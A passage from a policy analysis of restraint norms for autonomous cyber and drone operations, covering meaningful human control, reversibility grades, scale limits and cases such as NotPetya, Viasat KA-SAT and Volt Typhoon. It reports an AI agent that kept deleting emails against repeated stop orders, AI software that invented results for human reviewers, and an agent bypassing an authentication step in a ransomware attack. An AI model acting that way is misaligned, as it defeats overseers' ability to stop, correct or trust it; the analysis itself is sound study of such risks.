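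Finally, there must be **a means of stopping** the operation that does not depend on the software responding to commands. Saito and colleagues describe a small civilian example from February 2026. A user asked an AI agent to suggest emails for deletion but take no action. The agent lost that instruction during a long session, began deleting emails, and continued despite repeated orders to stop until the user killed the process manually. For a military agent, the safer design is to end the operation automatically unless someone renews its permission.

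This last requirement would make drones vulnerable to jamming, because they would break off whenever they lost their link. Resistance to jamming was the reason for making them autonomous, and Ukraine and Russia will not give it up while they are fighting. States at peace might accept the requirement for patrols near a rival's forces, where a mistaken attack would be worse than a lost drone.

### Is human control meaningful?

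These requirements amount to a version of "meaningful human control", a phrase that campaigners brought into the UN debate on autonomous weapons in the 2010s. Human control can easily be a formality, so "meaningful" specifies that a person should understand an attack well enough, and have enough power over it, for the decision to be truly theirs.

Sun Chenghao also presses this objection in his response to Sisson. He writes that in many systems that nominally keep a person in or on the loop, the human role shrinks to formal approval with little real chance to intervene. Anthropic's examples from GTG-1002 illustrate the danger. A person spent between two and twenty minutes reviewing hours of work, and relied on a summary by software known to invent results. An officer in that position could approve every request without exercising any real judgment.

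The objection is right about bad approval procedures, but approval can still help. Even an inattentive officer interrupts the automatic replies, so a response takes several minutes instead of twenty seconds and someone in the government knows about the exchange. For approval to do more than this, a state would have to give the officer evidence from a source other than the agent requesting approval, enough time to read it, and the freedom to refuse without hurting their career. Other governments could not check most of this. Kahl notes that they would struggle even to tell which drones carry AI software. A pledge of *meaningful* control is therefore mostly a pledge about internal procedure, which rivals will trust about as much as they trust each other in general.

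The other objection is that defenders cannot wait for human approval. A ship under missile attack has seconds to respond, and interceptors that fire automatically have protected ships for decades. No sensible norm would require approval for each shot, or each time software blocks traffic or isolates an infected machine on its own side's network.

This argument justifies speed in stopping an attack where it arrives, but not the same speed in disabling its source in another country, which is the step that set off the exchange between A and B. If A's software had only blocked the gang's traffic, B would have noticed nothing. Cross-border action seldom has to happen in seconds. In the same two examples from GTG-1002, human review took at most twenty minutes, while the software worked for one to six hours, so authorisation was not the slow part.

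Some cases remain hard, such as when a swarm of drones gathers just outside a state's airspace, or when local blocking fails while a hospital's systems go down. For these a state could prepare specific responses in advance and keep an officer on duty who can release them within a minute or two. That is slower than software, and the delay will occasionally allow some harm. A general exception for "defensive" action would do more harm, since A and B both thought they were defending themselves. It is safer to draw the line by location, allowing automatic action on a state's own networks and territory and requiring a human decision beyond them, although that line is less clear for armed forces that rent servers abroad.

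## Reversibility as a criterion

Reversibility is the degree to which someone can restore a target's function before lasting harm follows. NATO's cyber doctrine already includes it, and France treats limited or reversible effects as a reason why a use of force may fall short of an armed attack (*National position of France (2019)*, reprinted by CCDCOE, NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn). Reversibility is a practical criterion for a restraint norm because planners can design for it, and the victim's engineers can usually work out what has happened to their machines well before anyone proves who did it or why.

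### Three questions

Whether an operation is reversible depends on whether anyone can restore the target's function, who can do it, and whether they will finish before lasting harm sets in. Who can do it matters because a victim who needs the attacker to make the repair is under the attacker's control until it is done. The time available depends on the people who rely on the target, so the effects of the same malware can be reversible in one building but not in another.

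For the purposes of a norm, an operation is reversible only if restoring the system takes less time than people can manage without it.

In a hypothetical case, malware opens the circuit breakers that feed a hospital with eight hours of backup power, and the attackers can close them again with one command. If they do so after two hours, the hospital's generators will have covered the outage. If they wait 24 hours, the wards will have spent sixteen hours without electricity and patients on ventilators may have died, even though the breakers are intact and the same command still works.

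An attack that can be fully undone can therefore still cause irreversible harm. Planners also need to know *h*, and usually won't. The hospital's backup power may not last the expected eight hours, for instance because the fuel tank is half empty. A cautious rule would have planners assume that *h* is zero wherever they can't find out, which in practice would mean not attacking hospitals.

### Grades of effect

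The first two questions sort effects into four grades:

| Grade | Examples | Who can restore the function |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Interference | Jamming a radio link; flooding a website with traffic | Nobody has to. It returns when the sender stops. |
| 2. Locking | Encrypting files; holding back messages | The attacker, with the key, or the victim, with a good backup |
| 3. Wiping | Overwriting data or a device's built-in software, with the hardware intact | The victim or its supplier, by reinstalling |
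| 4. Destruction | Burning out a transformer; blowing up a fuel depot | Nobody. Someone has to build or buy a replacement. |

A higher grade means that the damage is harder to repair, not that the outcome is worse. Two minutes of jamming could bring down a helicopter, while wiping an archive that has a clean copy is a nuisance. Wiping also doesn't fit neatly into Sisson's division between disruption and destruction, because it destroys the data but leaves the machine intact.

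Reversibility is a property of the effect, not the weapon. The Aerospace Corporation notes that an operator can tune a high-power laser or microwave beam to blind a satellite's sensor temporarily or to burn it out. It would therefore be hard to specify which weapons a norm against "irreversible weapons" bans.

### Rowe's reversible cyberattacks

Could an attacker prepare the repair before launching the attack? Neil Rowe, a computer scientist at the US Naval Postgraduate School, thought so. Rowe (2010), in *Towards Reversible Cyberattacks*, describes four techniques:

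- Encrypt the victim's programs or data, and decrypt them when hostilities end.
- Scramble them by a recorded recipe, such as swapping two blocks of code, adding 13 to every byte (wrapping round at 256) and tacking two junk bytes on the end. Each step has an exact inverse, so the attacker can undo the steps in reverse order.
- Intercept the victim's messages, store them, and deliver them later.
- Make the victim's computers display false error messages, so that the staff think they are broken, and reveal the trick afterwards.

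All four are meant to be easy for the attacker to repair and hard for the victim to repair. The attacker therefore decides when the harm stops, which makes these attacks useful as pressure but also problematic.

Rowe acknowledges that attacks become harder to reverse over time. A victim may disconnect its systems, putting them out of the attacker's reach, or load the wrong backup and leave them in a mixed state that no procedure can undo. Late messages are better than none, but a delay in a computer that controls a hospital respirator can kill. False error messages leave people distrustful of their computers long afterwards.

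His example is Georgia in August 2008, when attackers flooded government and news websites as Russian troops invaded. The sites were fairly easy to repair once the flooding stopped, so this was mostly interference of the mildest grade. But the government couldn't tell its citizens what to do during the invasion, and restoring the sites later could not undo that.

Rowe suggests outlawing irreversible cyberattacks, by analogy with the campaign against landmines. He also thinks attackers would have their own reasons to comply. An attacker who expects to pay for the damage will prefer damage that is cheap to repair, and one who expects retaliation in kind will want the enemy to use reversible methods too. Both incentives depend on the victim knowing who attacked, so Rowe wants attackers to identify themselves, but few states that run deniable operations would do so.

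### Does loss of functionality count as damage?

Lawyers have argued about the middle grades for years, though in different terms. In the law that governs fighting during a war, "attack" has a technical meaning separate from "armed attack" in the UN Charter. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary. Anyone who launches one must distinguish military from civilian targets, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. Operations short of an attack come under much looser rules. The argument is over whether a cyber operation counts as violence if it stops a system from working without breaking anything.

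*International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, found 24 states whose published positions mention "attack". Six count a cyber operation as an attack only if it causes physical harm or something close to it, and twelve also accept some non-physical effects, such as a loss of functionality. The other six leave the matter open, and most states have said nothing about it.

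The disagreement affects what commanders must do to protect civilians. Biggio and Kastelic imagine wiper malware in the control system of a power grid that serves one military and one civilian data centre. The malware would delete data but damage nothing physical. On the narrow view, this is not an attack, and commanders owe civilians little beyond "constant care" to spare them. On the broad view, commanders must also weigh the loss of civilian data, and may not use malware that spreads through military and civilian files alike.

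Israel takes the narrow view that a mere loss of function does not make an operation an attack. Its position, as reproduced in the Cyber Policy Portal, adds that lawyers have never treated certain kinds of electronic warfare as attacks. France takes the broad view and counts an operation as an attack if the target stops providing its service, even temporarily, but only if the victim has to act to restore it, such as by repairing equipment or reinstalling a network. France does not count flooding a propaganda website as an attack, by analogy with jamming a broadcast.

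Some governments' positions are hard to classify. New Zealand refers to physical damage, "including loss of functionality, equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack". Biggio and Kastelic take this to mean permanent loss and classify New Zealand's view as narrow, while CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)* lists New Zealand among the states with the broad view.

France's test is the most useful of these for a restraint norm because it depends on something engineers can check. It clearly separates jamming from wiping. It is less clear about Rowe's encrypted files, since the attacker can decrypt them remotely without the victim having to do anything. Costa Rica says explicitly that encryption by ransomware could be an attack. Drafters can avoid much of this dispute by leaving out the words "attack" and "damage" and naming the effect, for example "disabling a system so that its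 owner must repair, replace or reinstall it".

### Satellites

The difference between reversible and irreversible interference is easiest to see in orbit, where wreckage can remain. Secure World Foundation's *Global Counterspace Capabilities* (2026), a yearly survey by an American non-profit, counts 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris from American, Russian, Chinese and Indian anti-satellite tests, of which 2,773, or about 40 percent, are still in orbit. Jamming a satellite's signal, or spoofing it with a false one, leaves no wreckage. Opinio Juris' *Silent Signals* (2026) describes both methods as reversible, cheap and hard to attribute.

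States behave accordingly. The Secure World Foundation finds that only non-destructive methods are being used in active conflicts. Project Ploughshares' *The Open-Ended Working Group on Reducing Space Threats* reports that support was growing in UN talks on space threats for a moratorium on destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. On non-kinetic interference, delegates converged only on "awareness" of its harmful effects.

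This is somewhat encouraging for a norm based on reversibility, but states might refrain from destroying satellites even without one, because the debris would endanger their own satellites and jamming is cheaper. This restraint has also not reduced interference. Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026) reports that jamming of navigation and communications satellites has increased, and that legal scholars agree that international law prohibits jamming satellites in peacetime. Opinio Juris, however, places the practice in a legal grey zone.

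### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017 Russian military intelligence released the NotPetya malware through a back door in M.E.Doc, an accounting program that most companies in Ukraine used for their tax reports. NotPetya encrypted computers and demanded a ransom, but it had no way to track the decryption keys, so paying was useless. It had in effect wiped the victims' files (grade 3), although they looked locked (grade 2).

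*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a study by three economists in the US Federal Reserve System, traces how the NotPetya malware spread and what it cost. NotPetya moved between networks without human help and reached multinational firms through their Ukrainian subsidiaries. It stole passwords from machines that lacked a security update and used them to enter machines that had it. The eight listed companies in the study reported costs of about $1.8 billion, including $670 million at the drug maker Merck, which could not fill some vaccine orders, and $400 million at FedEx. Their customers lost another $7.3 billion on a conservative estimate, about four times as much. The study left out firms in Ukraine and Russia and could not cover government agencies or hospitals, so the real total was higher.

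Recovery times varied widely. The shipping company Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, and lost only a fifth of its volume in the meantime because staff handled the rest manually. Its chairman said such a rebuild would normally take at least six months, according to Supply Chain Dive. At TNT, FedEx's European business, staff were still doing some work by hand six weeks after the attack.

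NotPetya does badly on the three questions. Companies could restore their functions, but only on their own, because the attackers had kept no decryption keys. Restoration often came after lasting harm. For example, Crosignani and colleagues found that affected customers became more likely to drop the suppliers that NotPetya had hit and find new ones. Maersk's ten-day recovery was due more to its staff than to any restraint in the malware's design, so a norm shouldn't credit the attacker for it.

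### The Viasat KA-SAT attack

At about 03:00 UTC on 24 February 2022, as Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, customers' modems on the KA-SAT satellite broadband network started flooding it with malicious traffic. Soon afterwards, modems across much of Europe dropped off the network and did not try to reconnect. The *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* by Viasat, the network's owner, explains that the intruders entered through a misconfigured remote-access device, reached the part of the network that manages the modems, and sent legitimate commands that overwrote key data in the modems' memory. The outage hit several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. Britain, the EU and the United States attributed the attack to Russia, according to BTW Media's *Viasat KA-SAT and the satellite outage that exposed wartime dependency*.

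Viasat found no damage to any electronic component and wrote that a factory reset would fully restore the modems. Yet by the end of March it had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements, which it called the most efficient way to restore service where over-the-air updates were not enough. The security researcher Ruben Santamarta obtained an affected modem and found its memory heavily corrupted. Hackaday's *The Great Euro Sat Hack Should Be A Warning To Us All* (2022) reports that some modems would not even show status lights. Both accounts can hold, because the hardware was sound but the practical remedy for a household whose modem no longer worked was a replacement.

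The first Tallinn manual counts a loss of function as damage if repairing it requires replacing physical components. Israel's position implies that the 30,000 new modems did not meet that condition, because it judges damage on technical grounds and disregards how the victim chooses to deal with the loss. Under France's test, it is enough that the victim had to act. The attack is a clear case of wiping, so a norm that named wiping would cover it without requiring anyone to decide whether a modem that needs a reset is "damaged".

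Recovery has no single date. Viasat says the network was largely stable within hours and fully stable within several days, but does not say when the last customer was back online. *Defending KA-SAT*, DEF CON's summary of a talk by the company, describes how the attackers continued to attack the network for many weeks.

There is also no good measure of the harm while the service was down. CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)* cites a Reuters report in which a Ukrainian official spoke of a "huge loss in communications" at the start of the war. If the attackers mainly wanted to cut communications during the first hours of the invasion, even a complete recovery within a week came too late to matter.

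### Drones and software that spreads

A drone strike cannot be made reversible by design, so the useful property for armed drones is whether the sender can still call off the attack. This is possible only while the radio link holds.

But drones are used for more than strikes. If an unarmed drone enters another state's airspace and forces an airport to close, flights can resume once it leaves, although the sender keeps whatever the drone filmed. Jamming a patrol drone interferes with it if the drone flies home when it loses contact, but destroys it if the drone falls into the sea. Whoever jams it may not know which will happen. In the earlier example of states A and B, disabling the relay was reversible, but shooting down the two drones was not.

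A norm that relies on reversibility alone also ranks some operations oddly, because reversibility reflects whether harm lasts rather than how much harm there is. Shooting down a cheap, unmanned aircraft is irreversible but may hurt nobody, while a two-day power cut is technically reversible but may kill people.

Software that spreads by itself is also hard to reverse, because the sender cannot repair a machine it doesn't know it has infected. Even if the attackers behind NotPetya had kept every decryption key, they would have needed to reach computers in companies they had perhaps never heard of, many of them disconnected by then. Rowe argues in *War Crimes from Cyber-Weapons* that cyberattacks spread so easily that they can be nearly as uncontrollable as biological weapons. A norm could reasonably treat any self-spreading tool as irreversible unless it stays within a list of named systems.

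When an AI agent chooses its own steps, undoing them in reverse order works only if the agent has recorded every change. If it takes forty steps and logs thirty-nine, the repair may leave the system in a worse state than the attack did. The agent may also cause an effect of a higher grade than its commander approved, for instance by deleting files to free disk space during an operation approved as a temporary disruption. An authorisation that names the permitted effect should therefore also set a maximum grade, and the agent should not have the access it would need to exceed it.

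### Objections and replies

States may use reversible tools more readily. Max Smeets, a scholar of cyber conflict, sees this as an advantage in C4ISRNET's *Why reversible cyberattacks could become standard in digital warfare* (2018), saying that if an attacker can reverse collateral damage, "there are more options for usage". Rowe concedes that reversibility lowers the attacker's costs but argues that outrage, sanctions and counterattacks still deter. However, those deterrents depend on knowing who is responsible, which deniable operations are designed to conceal.

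Whether it is bad for states to use reversible operations more readily depends on what those operations replace. People are better off if a state locks a radar's software instead of bombing the radar, but worse off if the state would otherwise have done nothing. The rise in satellite jamming suggests that the second case occurs. Drafters can limit the danger by writing the norm only as a prohibition on certain irreversible operations and stating expressly that it does not authorize reversible ones, which remain subject to existing law.

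A victim also cannot know during an outage that it will end. NotPetya looked like ordinary ransomware. Viasat's engineers needed up to 36 hours to establish that something had overwritten the modems' memory, and a government in a crisis may have to decide how to respond sooner than that. Rowe proposes that attackers attach a cryptographic signature, which would at least show the victim whom to ask. But the victim would still have to believe an enemy's assurance that the effect is temporary. Rowe's deception technique makes this problem worse, because a government that wrongly thinks its systems are broken will respond as if they were. A norm should rule out using the technique against military systems, even if it does not damage them.

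This objection is right that reversibility can do little during a crisis. It is weaker against reversibility as a rule for planners, who know what they have built, or as a standard for judging an operation after the engineers have finished their work.

Finally, restoration may depend on the attacker's good faith. Rowe proposes that a neutral party such as the United Nations hold the decryption key and repair two enemies' systems in alternating stages so that neither gains an advantage. But an attacker who deposits a key admits responsibility to the neutral party, which can't be sure the key works until it tries it on the victim's machines.

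A simpler test would ignore the attacker's promises to undo an effect. An effect would count as reversible only if it ends by itself, or if the victim can end it with its own staff and backups, in time to prevent lasting harm. Jamming that stops on a timer unless an officer renews it could pass. Encrypting files so that only the attacker's key can open them would fail, even if the attacker intends to hand over the key. Because this test would give the attacker less reason to hand over the key, the norm should still require the attacker to do so and treat a refusal as a further violation.

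## Scale as a criterion

A restraint norm needs to measure scale as well as reversibility, because jamming that stops on a timer is reversible whether it silences one radio or every radio in a country. Scale is how many systems and people an operation affects, over what area and for how long. Drafters can count it for one operation or across a campaign. The "scale and effects" test for armed attacks sets no minimum for any of these quantities, and an operation can be large by one and small by another.

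### What scale counts

| Quantity | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons launched | Drones, missiles or copies of a program that the attacker sends | A hundred decoys count for more than one large bomb. |
| Systems reached | Machines that the attacker enters or disables | One management server may control thousands of others. |
| People affected | Those who lose a service or suffer injury | A hospital may count as one electricity customer. |
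| Area | The territory over which the operation takes effect | A drone can cross a country without harming anyone. |
| Duration | How long the access or the effect lasts | An intruder can hold access for years and disrupt nothing. |
| Spillover | Harm to states outside the dispute | It may reflect carelessness more than the size of the plan. |

The number of weapons launched is a nearly useless measure of scale for software that copies itself, as NotPetya did. An attacker knows how many drones took off or which machines were on the target list, but can only estimate how many people will lose a service. The victim can count those people afterwards, but may never learn what the attacker launched. A limit on the number of people affected most closely matches the harm that a norm should prevent, but a planner can comply with it only by leaving a margin for error.

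Electricity companies combine two of the quantities into customer-hours, multiplying the number of customers who lose power by the hours they go without it. Customer-hours are easy to add up, but an outage affecting 50,000 customers for two hours and one affecting 1,000 customers for a hundred hours both total 100,000, although in winter the second is far more likely to kill somebody.

### Size without staff

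A service that wanted to break into a hundred networks used to need many skilled people or a great deal of time. AISI estimates that its easier test network would take a human expert 20 hours, so a hundred such networks would take one expert a working year. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on the harder Zero Energy network cost $168 each, so a hundred would cost about $17,000, and all could run at once. Breaking into defended networks would cost more, but labor would no longer be the main cost.

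Ordinary automation had already weakened the link between the size of an operation and the number of people needed to run it. CyberScoop's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* describes QScan, a tool that US officials attribute to a front company funded by the Chinese government. On one day in 2024, QScan processed more than two million scanning and exploit tasks. Most such tasks only test whether a system can be entered, so the figure is a poor measure of how many networks its operators entered.

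AI agents can also adapt when an attempt fails. Just Security's *Aggregating Illegality* describes a July 2026 ransomware attack in which an agent reportedly got past a failed authentication step in thirty-one seconds and continued. It also quotes Microsoft researcher Geoff McDonald, who sees "little stopping threat actors from operating thousands or tens of thousands of simultaneous campaigns".

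Size is now weaker evidence of who ordered an operation. A thousand simultaneous intrusions once implied a large organisation and probably a decision by senior officials, but now a small unit, or a test that got out of control, might produce them. An officer who authorises an autonomous operation should set a maximum number of systems as well as a permitted effect and an expiry time, because a shortage of staff will no longer stop the operation from growing. Drone operations are harder to expand because each drone still has to be built.

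### When small acts add up

If software makes small operations cheap, an attacker can replace one large operation with many small ones. Under what international lawyers call the accumulation of events doctrine, or *Nadelstichtaktik* (German for "needle-prick tactics"), a series of related acts may together amount to an armed attack even if none of them does so alone. Opinio Juris' *Deterring the Next Invasion* (2023) describes how Israel used this argument in the 1970s to justify bombarding Palestine Liberation Organization strongholds in Lebanon after a series of small attacks.

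The International Court of Justice has never explicitly adopted the doctrine, but its judges have reasoned as if it could apply. According to Just Security, they asked in *Nicaragua* whether cross-border incursions amounted "singly or collectively" to an armed attack, and in *Oil Platforms* they considered the incidents in combination.

NATO took up the idea for cyber operations at its Brussels summit in June 2021, where its leaders recognised that the impact of "significant malicious cumulative cyber activities" might, in certain circumstances, amount to an armed attack. The alliance's press office told Defense One's *When Does a ‘Cyber Attack’ Demand Retaliation?* (2021) that the leaders had chosen "cumulative" deliberately, because several low-impact incidents by the same actor can do as much damage as one destructive attack. NATO's *Vilnius Summit Communiqué* (2023) repeated that a "single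 or cumulative set" of malicious cyber activities could lead the allies to invoke Article 5, the treaty's mutual-defence clause, and that they would decide case by case.

It remains unclear how incidents would be counted together. Defense One asked whether criminal ransomware or non-destructive espionage would count, and whether the incidents must fall within a limited time. NATO has not settled either question in its later wording. In July, NATO (2026) condemned Russia's "persistent malicious cyber activities" without mentioning Article 5 or cumulative effects. China's Foreign Ministry had accused the alliance of double standards over the Vilnius wording, according to Global Times (2023).

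Christian Tams warned that the doctrine could become an "open-ended license to use force", since a state with a long enough list of grievances could always find a total that justified war. In the Lieber Institute's *Low-Intensity Cyber Operations and Regulation of the Resort to Force* (2024), Angela Morello objects specifically to applying it to cyber operations. Small border raids are already uses of force, so adding them up only makes the force graver, but a cyber operation that disrupts a service for an hour may not be force at all. In her view, governments that add such operations together are lowering the threshold below what the Charter traditionally covered. Kliem, in *You can’t cyber in here, this is the War Room!*, goes further and rejects judging cyberattacks by their effects, partly because lawyers agree that economic sanctions are not force.

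As Morello points out, twenty temporary outages add up to an armed attack only if a temporary outage can count as force, and governments disagree about whether it can. France adds up the effects instead of the acts. This works if the outages eventually kill people or wreck a hospital's equipment, but it doesn't help much if they only inconvenience customers, even a large number of them.

Proving that the incidents belong together is also a problem. Belgium asks for links "in time, source, and cause". An attacker who knows this will try to make the incidents look unrelated. AI agents may make them look unrelated without anyone intending it, because each agent can develop its own way of working. Investigators who used to recognise a group by its habits would have less evidence to link the incidents.

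Just Security suggests applying accumulation to lesser violations. Canada already holds that a series of cyber activities can violate territorial sovereignty even if no single one would. Tams's worry largely disappears at this level because a violation of sovereignty alone gives no right to use force in reply. The same reasoning favours accumulation in a soft-law norm, whose breach doesn't authorise force either. But a government invoking self-defence would certainly cite the fact that its attacker had exceeded an agreed total.

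### Ten power cuts

Suppose a norm forbids a state from causing more than 500,000 customer-hours of power outages in another state. In one month, an attacker carries out ten intrusions, each of which cuts power to 50,000 customers for two hours, or 100,000 customer-hours. The attacker has complied if the limit applies to each intrusion separately, but if it applies to the monthly total, the attacker has caused 1,000,000 customer-hours of outages, twice the limit.

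Everything then depends on the period over which the norm adds. Let the intrusions fall three days apart, on days 1, 4, 7 and so on up to day 28:

| Length of window | Most intrusions in any such window | Customer-hours | Over the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 | 100,000 | No |
| 7 days | 3 | 300,000 | No |
| 14 days | 5 | 500,000 | No, exactly at it |
| 30 days | 10 | 1,000,000 | Yes |

The norm also has to count intrusions over a rolling window. If it counted by calendar month and the campaign began mid-month, five intrusions would fall in each month and neither total would exceed the limit.

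Even a moving 30-day window lets a patient attacker carry out five such intrusions every 30 days indefinitely. That is about sixty a year, or six million customer-hours, twelve times the limit. If the window were a year and the limit stayed the same, the sixth intrusion would exceed it. But old incidents would also count for longer, and investigators would have to connect events many months apart. Drafters could instead use two limits, for example 500,000 in any 30 days and two million in any year, which would limit the attacker to twenty intrusions a year.

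The total depends on whether operations against different victims, or by different attackers, are counted together. If the ten intrusions hit ten allied countries once each, no single victim has lost more than 100,000 customer-hours. If two friendly governments carried out five each, neither has exceeded the limit. Paul Ducheine, a brigadier-general at NATO's defence college, argues that the alliance should add across both victims and attackers. The Lieber Institute's *The “Aggregated” Accumulation of Events Doctrine* (2026) sets out his fictional example, set in 2031, in which a poisoned phone update, ransomware on a railway and sabotage of a power line hit several European states. The evidence points to Belarus, Russia and a hacking group with Russian ties, and NATO treats the three incidents as one armed attack. Ducheine accepts that the attackers must be sufficiently related, and that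 proving this may take a long time.

Adding up the harm a government does to different victims makes sense for a restraint norm, because the norm concerns how much harm that government does and the government knows about all of its own operations. Adding up the harm done by different governments is riskier, because without proof that they coordinated, one could break the norm through something another did.

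### Drones over Poland

The Polish incursion of September 2025 shows that even a simple count is hard to apply. Drones entered Polish airspace over several hours on the night of 9–10 September, during a Russian attack on Ukraine. Polish authorities detected 19 violations, and Poland and its allies shot down up to four drones, according to The Republic's *NATO's first battle with Russian drones inside its own borders*. Searchers found fragments about 554 kilometres inside the country (Newsday, 2025). Earlier incursions had involved one or two drones, and *Russia's drone incursions* (Buchanan Ponczek and Linnainmäki, 2025) calls the scale and depth of this one unprecedented.

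The incursion was small, though, in the number of people it affected. The press photographed damage that included the destroyed roof of a house near Lublin. Poland asked for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which doesn't require an armed attack, and the alliance reinforced its eastern air defences through Operation Eastern Sentry (Clingendael, 2025). A NATO source told Reuters that the alliance was not treating the incursion as an attack, according to Euromaidan Press' *NATO jets shoot down Russian drones in Poland* (2025).

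The same source spoke of six to ten drones, well short of 19. General Alexus Grynkewich, NATO's top commander in Europe, said soon afterwards that the number remained unconfirmed. Violations can also outnumber drones, because one aircraft can cross a border more than once, and Ukrainian monitors reported that some of the drones had flown back into Ukraine. If a norm had set a limit of ten drones, nobody could have said in the first days whether Russia had broken it.

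Polish officials used the number of drones mainly as evidence of intent. Foreign Minister Radek Sikorski said one or two drones might have been a malfunction, but it "defies imagination" that 19 were an accident. Russia denied targeting Poland and claimed its drones lacked the range to get there. Belarus said jamming had sent some of them off course. CFR, an American foreign-policy institute, found good reason to doubt both governments' accounts, given the number of drones, their flight paths and photographs of the wreckage.

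Sikorski's inference is strong if the drones went astray independently. If each of 400 drones had a one-in-a-hundred chance of wandering into Poland, on average four would do so, and the chance of 19 or more would be below one in ten million. But drones that share software and fly through the same jamming can all fail together, so a single accident could send 19 astray. It is therefore impossible to tell a plan from a shared fault by the number alone. This will become harder as more drones run the same software.

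A norm could avoid the question of intent. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, called the incursion "reckless" regardless of Russia's intent, according to the Arms Control Association's *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland*. If states had promised to keep armed drones out of a neighbour's airspace and to warn the neighbour if they lost control of any, Russia would have broken that promise even if the Belarusian account is correct. The number of drones would then affect only how serious the breach was.

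### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon, which US officials describe as a Chinese state hacking group, presents the opposite difficulty, because it reached many systems but investigators have reported no disruption to them. CISA (2024), the US cybersecurity agency, found signs that the group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. Officials think it is prepositioning, or gaining access in peacetime to cause disruption later. In a statement published by TSA (2024), the US transport security agency, they described evidence that China was preparing for destructive attacks in a major crisis. China denies the accusations and calls them politically motivated, according to *FBI*, a report in the Slovenian newspaper Slovenske novice.

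The latest findings suggest that the access is broader still. In October 2026 researchers at the American telecoms company Lumen described Silent Train, a chain of hacked routers and other devices that Volt Typhoon assembles for a session and then dismantles. They have notified hundreds of victims, including water, energy, transport and aviation organisations, but warn that their observations are not "a complete census", according to The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026). The group often targeted the software that administrators use to manage whole networks. Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026) explains that this let it avoid working through a network machine by machine, so a count of the servers it entered would greatly understate what it could control.

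In early 2024, OODA Loop noted that the group's exposed activities had so far been limited to espionage, and Lumen's findings likewise concern access and theft. Measured in customer-hours of disruption, the scale of such intrusions is zero, even if there are hundreds of them. Yet in *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers*, NPR's McLaughlin (2026) cites officials as saying that adversaries with such access could shut off power or block ports.

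Drafters could measure scale in three ways, each with a problem. A norm that counts only actual effects permits Volt Typhoon's intrusions until they cause a power outage. One that counts the systems reached forbids espionage, and the major powers won't sign it. A limit on potential effects would require governments to agree on what an intruder could have done and, in practice, on what the intruder meant to do. A compromise ban on planting destructive code might not cover Volt Typhoon, which relies largely on stolen accounts and tools already present in its victims' systems and may not plant any such code.

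Autonomy makes the number of systems an intruder can access more important. A group with footholds in three hundred utilities once needed many operators to use them all on the same night. AI agents could remove that limit, and an operation with no measurable effect could become a very large one with little warning to the victim. A norm against prepositioning will have to name the systems that states must stay out of, such as the controls of power grids and water plants, because measuring scale would not reveal the danger in time.

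### Swarms as weapons of mass destruction

Some writers propose a different kind of limit for armed drones, under which states would treat those with large enough effects as weapons of mass destruction, like chemical or biological arms. Zachary Kallenborn applied this idea to armed, fully autonomous drone swarms in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, a study for the US Air Force. In a later article for the Modern War Institute, he defines these swarms as groups of armed drones that collaborate towards shared objectives, move by themselves and select their own targets. Viveros Álvarez (2024) uses the same label in *Drone Swarms as Weapons of Mass Destruction*.

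Kallenborn argues that such swarms can exceed any casualty threshold set for mass destruction, and that they cannot reliably tell civilians from soldiers because autonomous decision-making is limited and swarms are complex. START's *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, a summary of one of his talks, compares them to chemical weapons, non-contagious biological weapons and, potentially, low-yield nuclear weapons. He concedes that they are unlikely to match most major nuclear weapons.

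The number of people a swarm could kill does not justify the classification by itself, since enough rifles could kill as many. A better reason is that one officer can launch a swarm, however large, while using more rifles requires more soldiers, who can refuse, desert or run out. The argument about telling civilians from soldiers is more fragile, since it depends on the quality of the software and where the swarm flies.

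Critics can question both the term "weapon of mass destruction" and the capabilities of drone swarms. US government bodies have used at least twenty definitions of the term, according to The National Interest's *The U.S. Army's New Weapon of Mass Destruction*. Kallenborn (2020), in *In Defense of ‘WMD’*, thinks the term is worth keeping but accepts that it has clear flaws. He recounts the complaint that, before the Iraq war, it equated suspected chemical and biological arms with far more dangerous nuclear ones. In *Swarming Drones*, Kallenborn notes that swarms are vulnerable to information countermeasures and need a strong industrial base, so a small group could not easily assemble a very large swarm.

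Classifying large swarms as weapons of mass destruction could also give Russia another argument for nuclear use, because it reserves the right to answer such weapons with nuclear ones. A restraint norm could avoid that label and still forbid the launch of armed swarms that select their own targets. It would have to define a swarm by collaboration among the drones as well as by their number, because hundreds of drones that each fly a programmed route are not a swarm in Kallenborn's sense.

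### Operations just below the limit

A published numerical threshold may encourage attackers to stop just short of it. NATO avoids setting one partly for this reason. David van Weel, then a senior NATO official, told The Christian Science Monitor that "there is no set bar" and that this uncertainty deters attackers (*With Russian hackers in mind, NATO takes hard look at cyber strategy*).

Vagueness has not deterred much at the lower end, where Russian campaigns against allies have continued for years. It may have prevented larger operations, but this is hard to test because nobody can observe the attacks that a government decided against.

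Staying just below a limit also takes more control than the objection implies. The patient attacker in the example can carry out five intrusions in 30 days and stay within the limit only if each outage ends within two hours. If engineers need four hours to restore power after one intrusion, the total rises to 600,000 customer-hours. An attacker who wants to stay within the limit must therefore leave a margin, and a wider one when software chooses some of the steps. The need for a margin restrains only states that mind being caught over the limit.

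Officials will treat a limit as an allowance, as the objection holds. A sentence stating that smaller operations remain subject to existing law would help lawyers more than it would restrain planners. For acts that states want to forbid outright, such as cutting power to a hospital, the limit should be zero.

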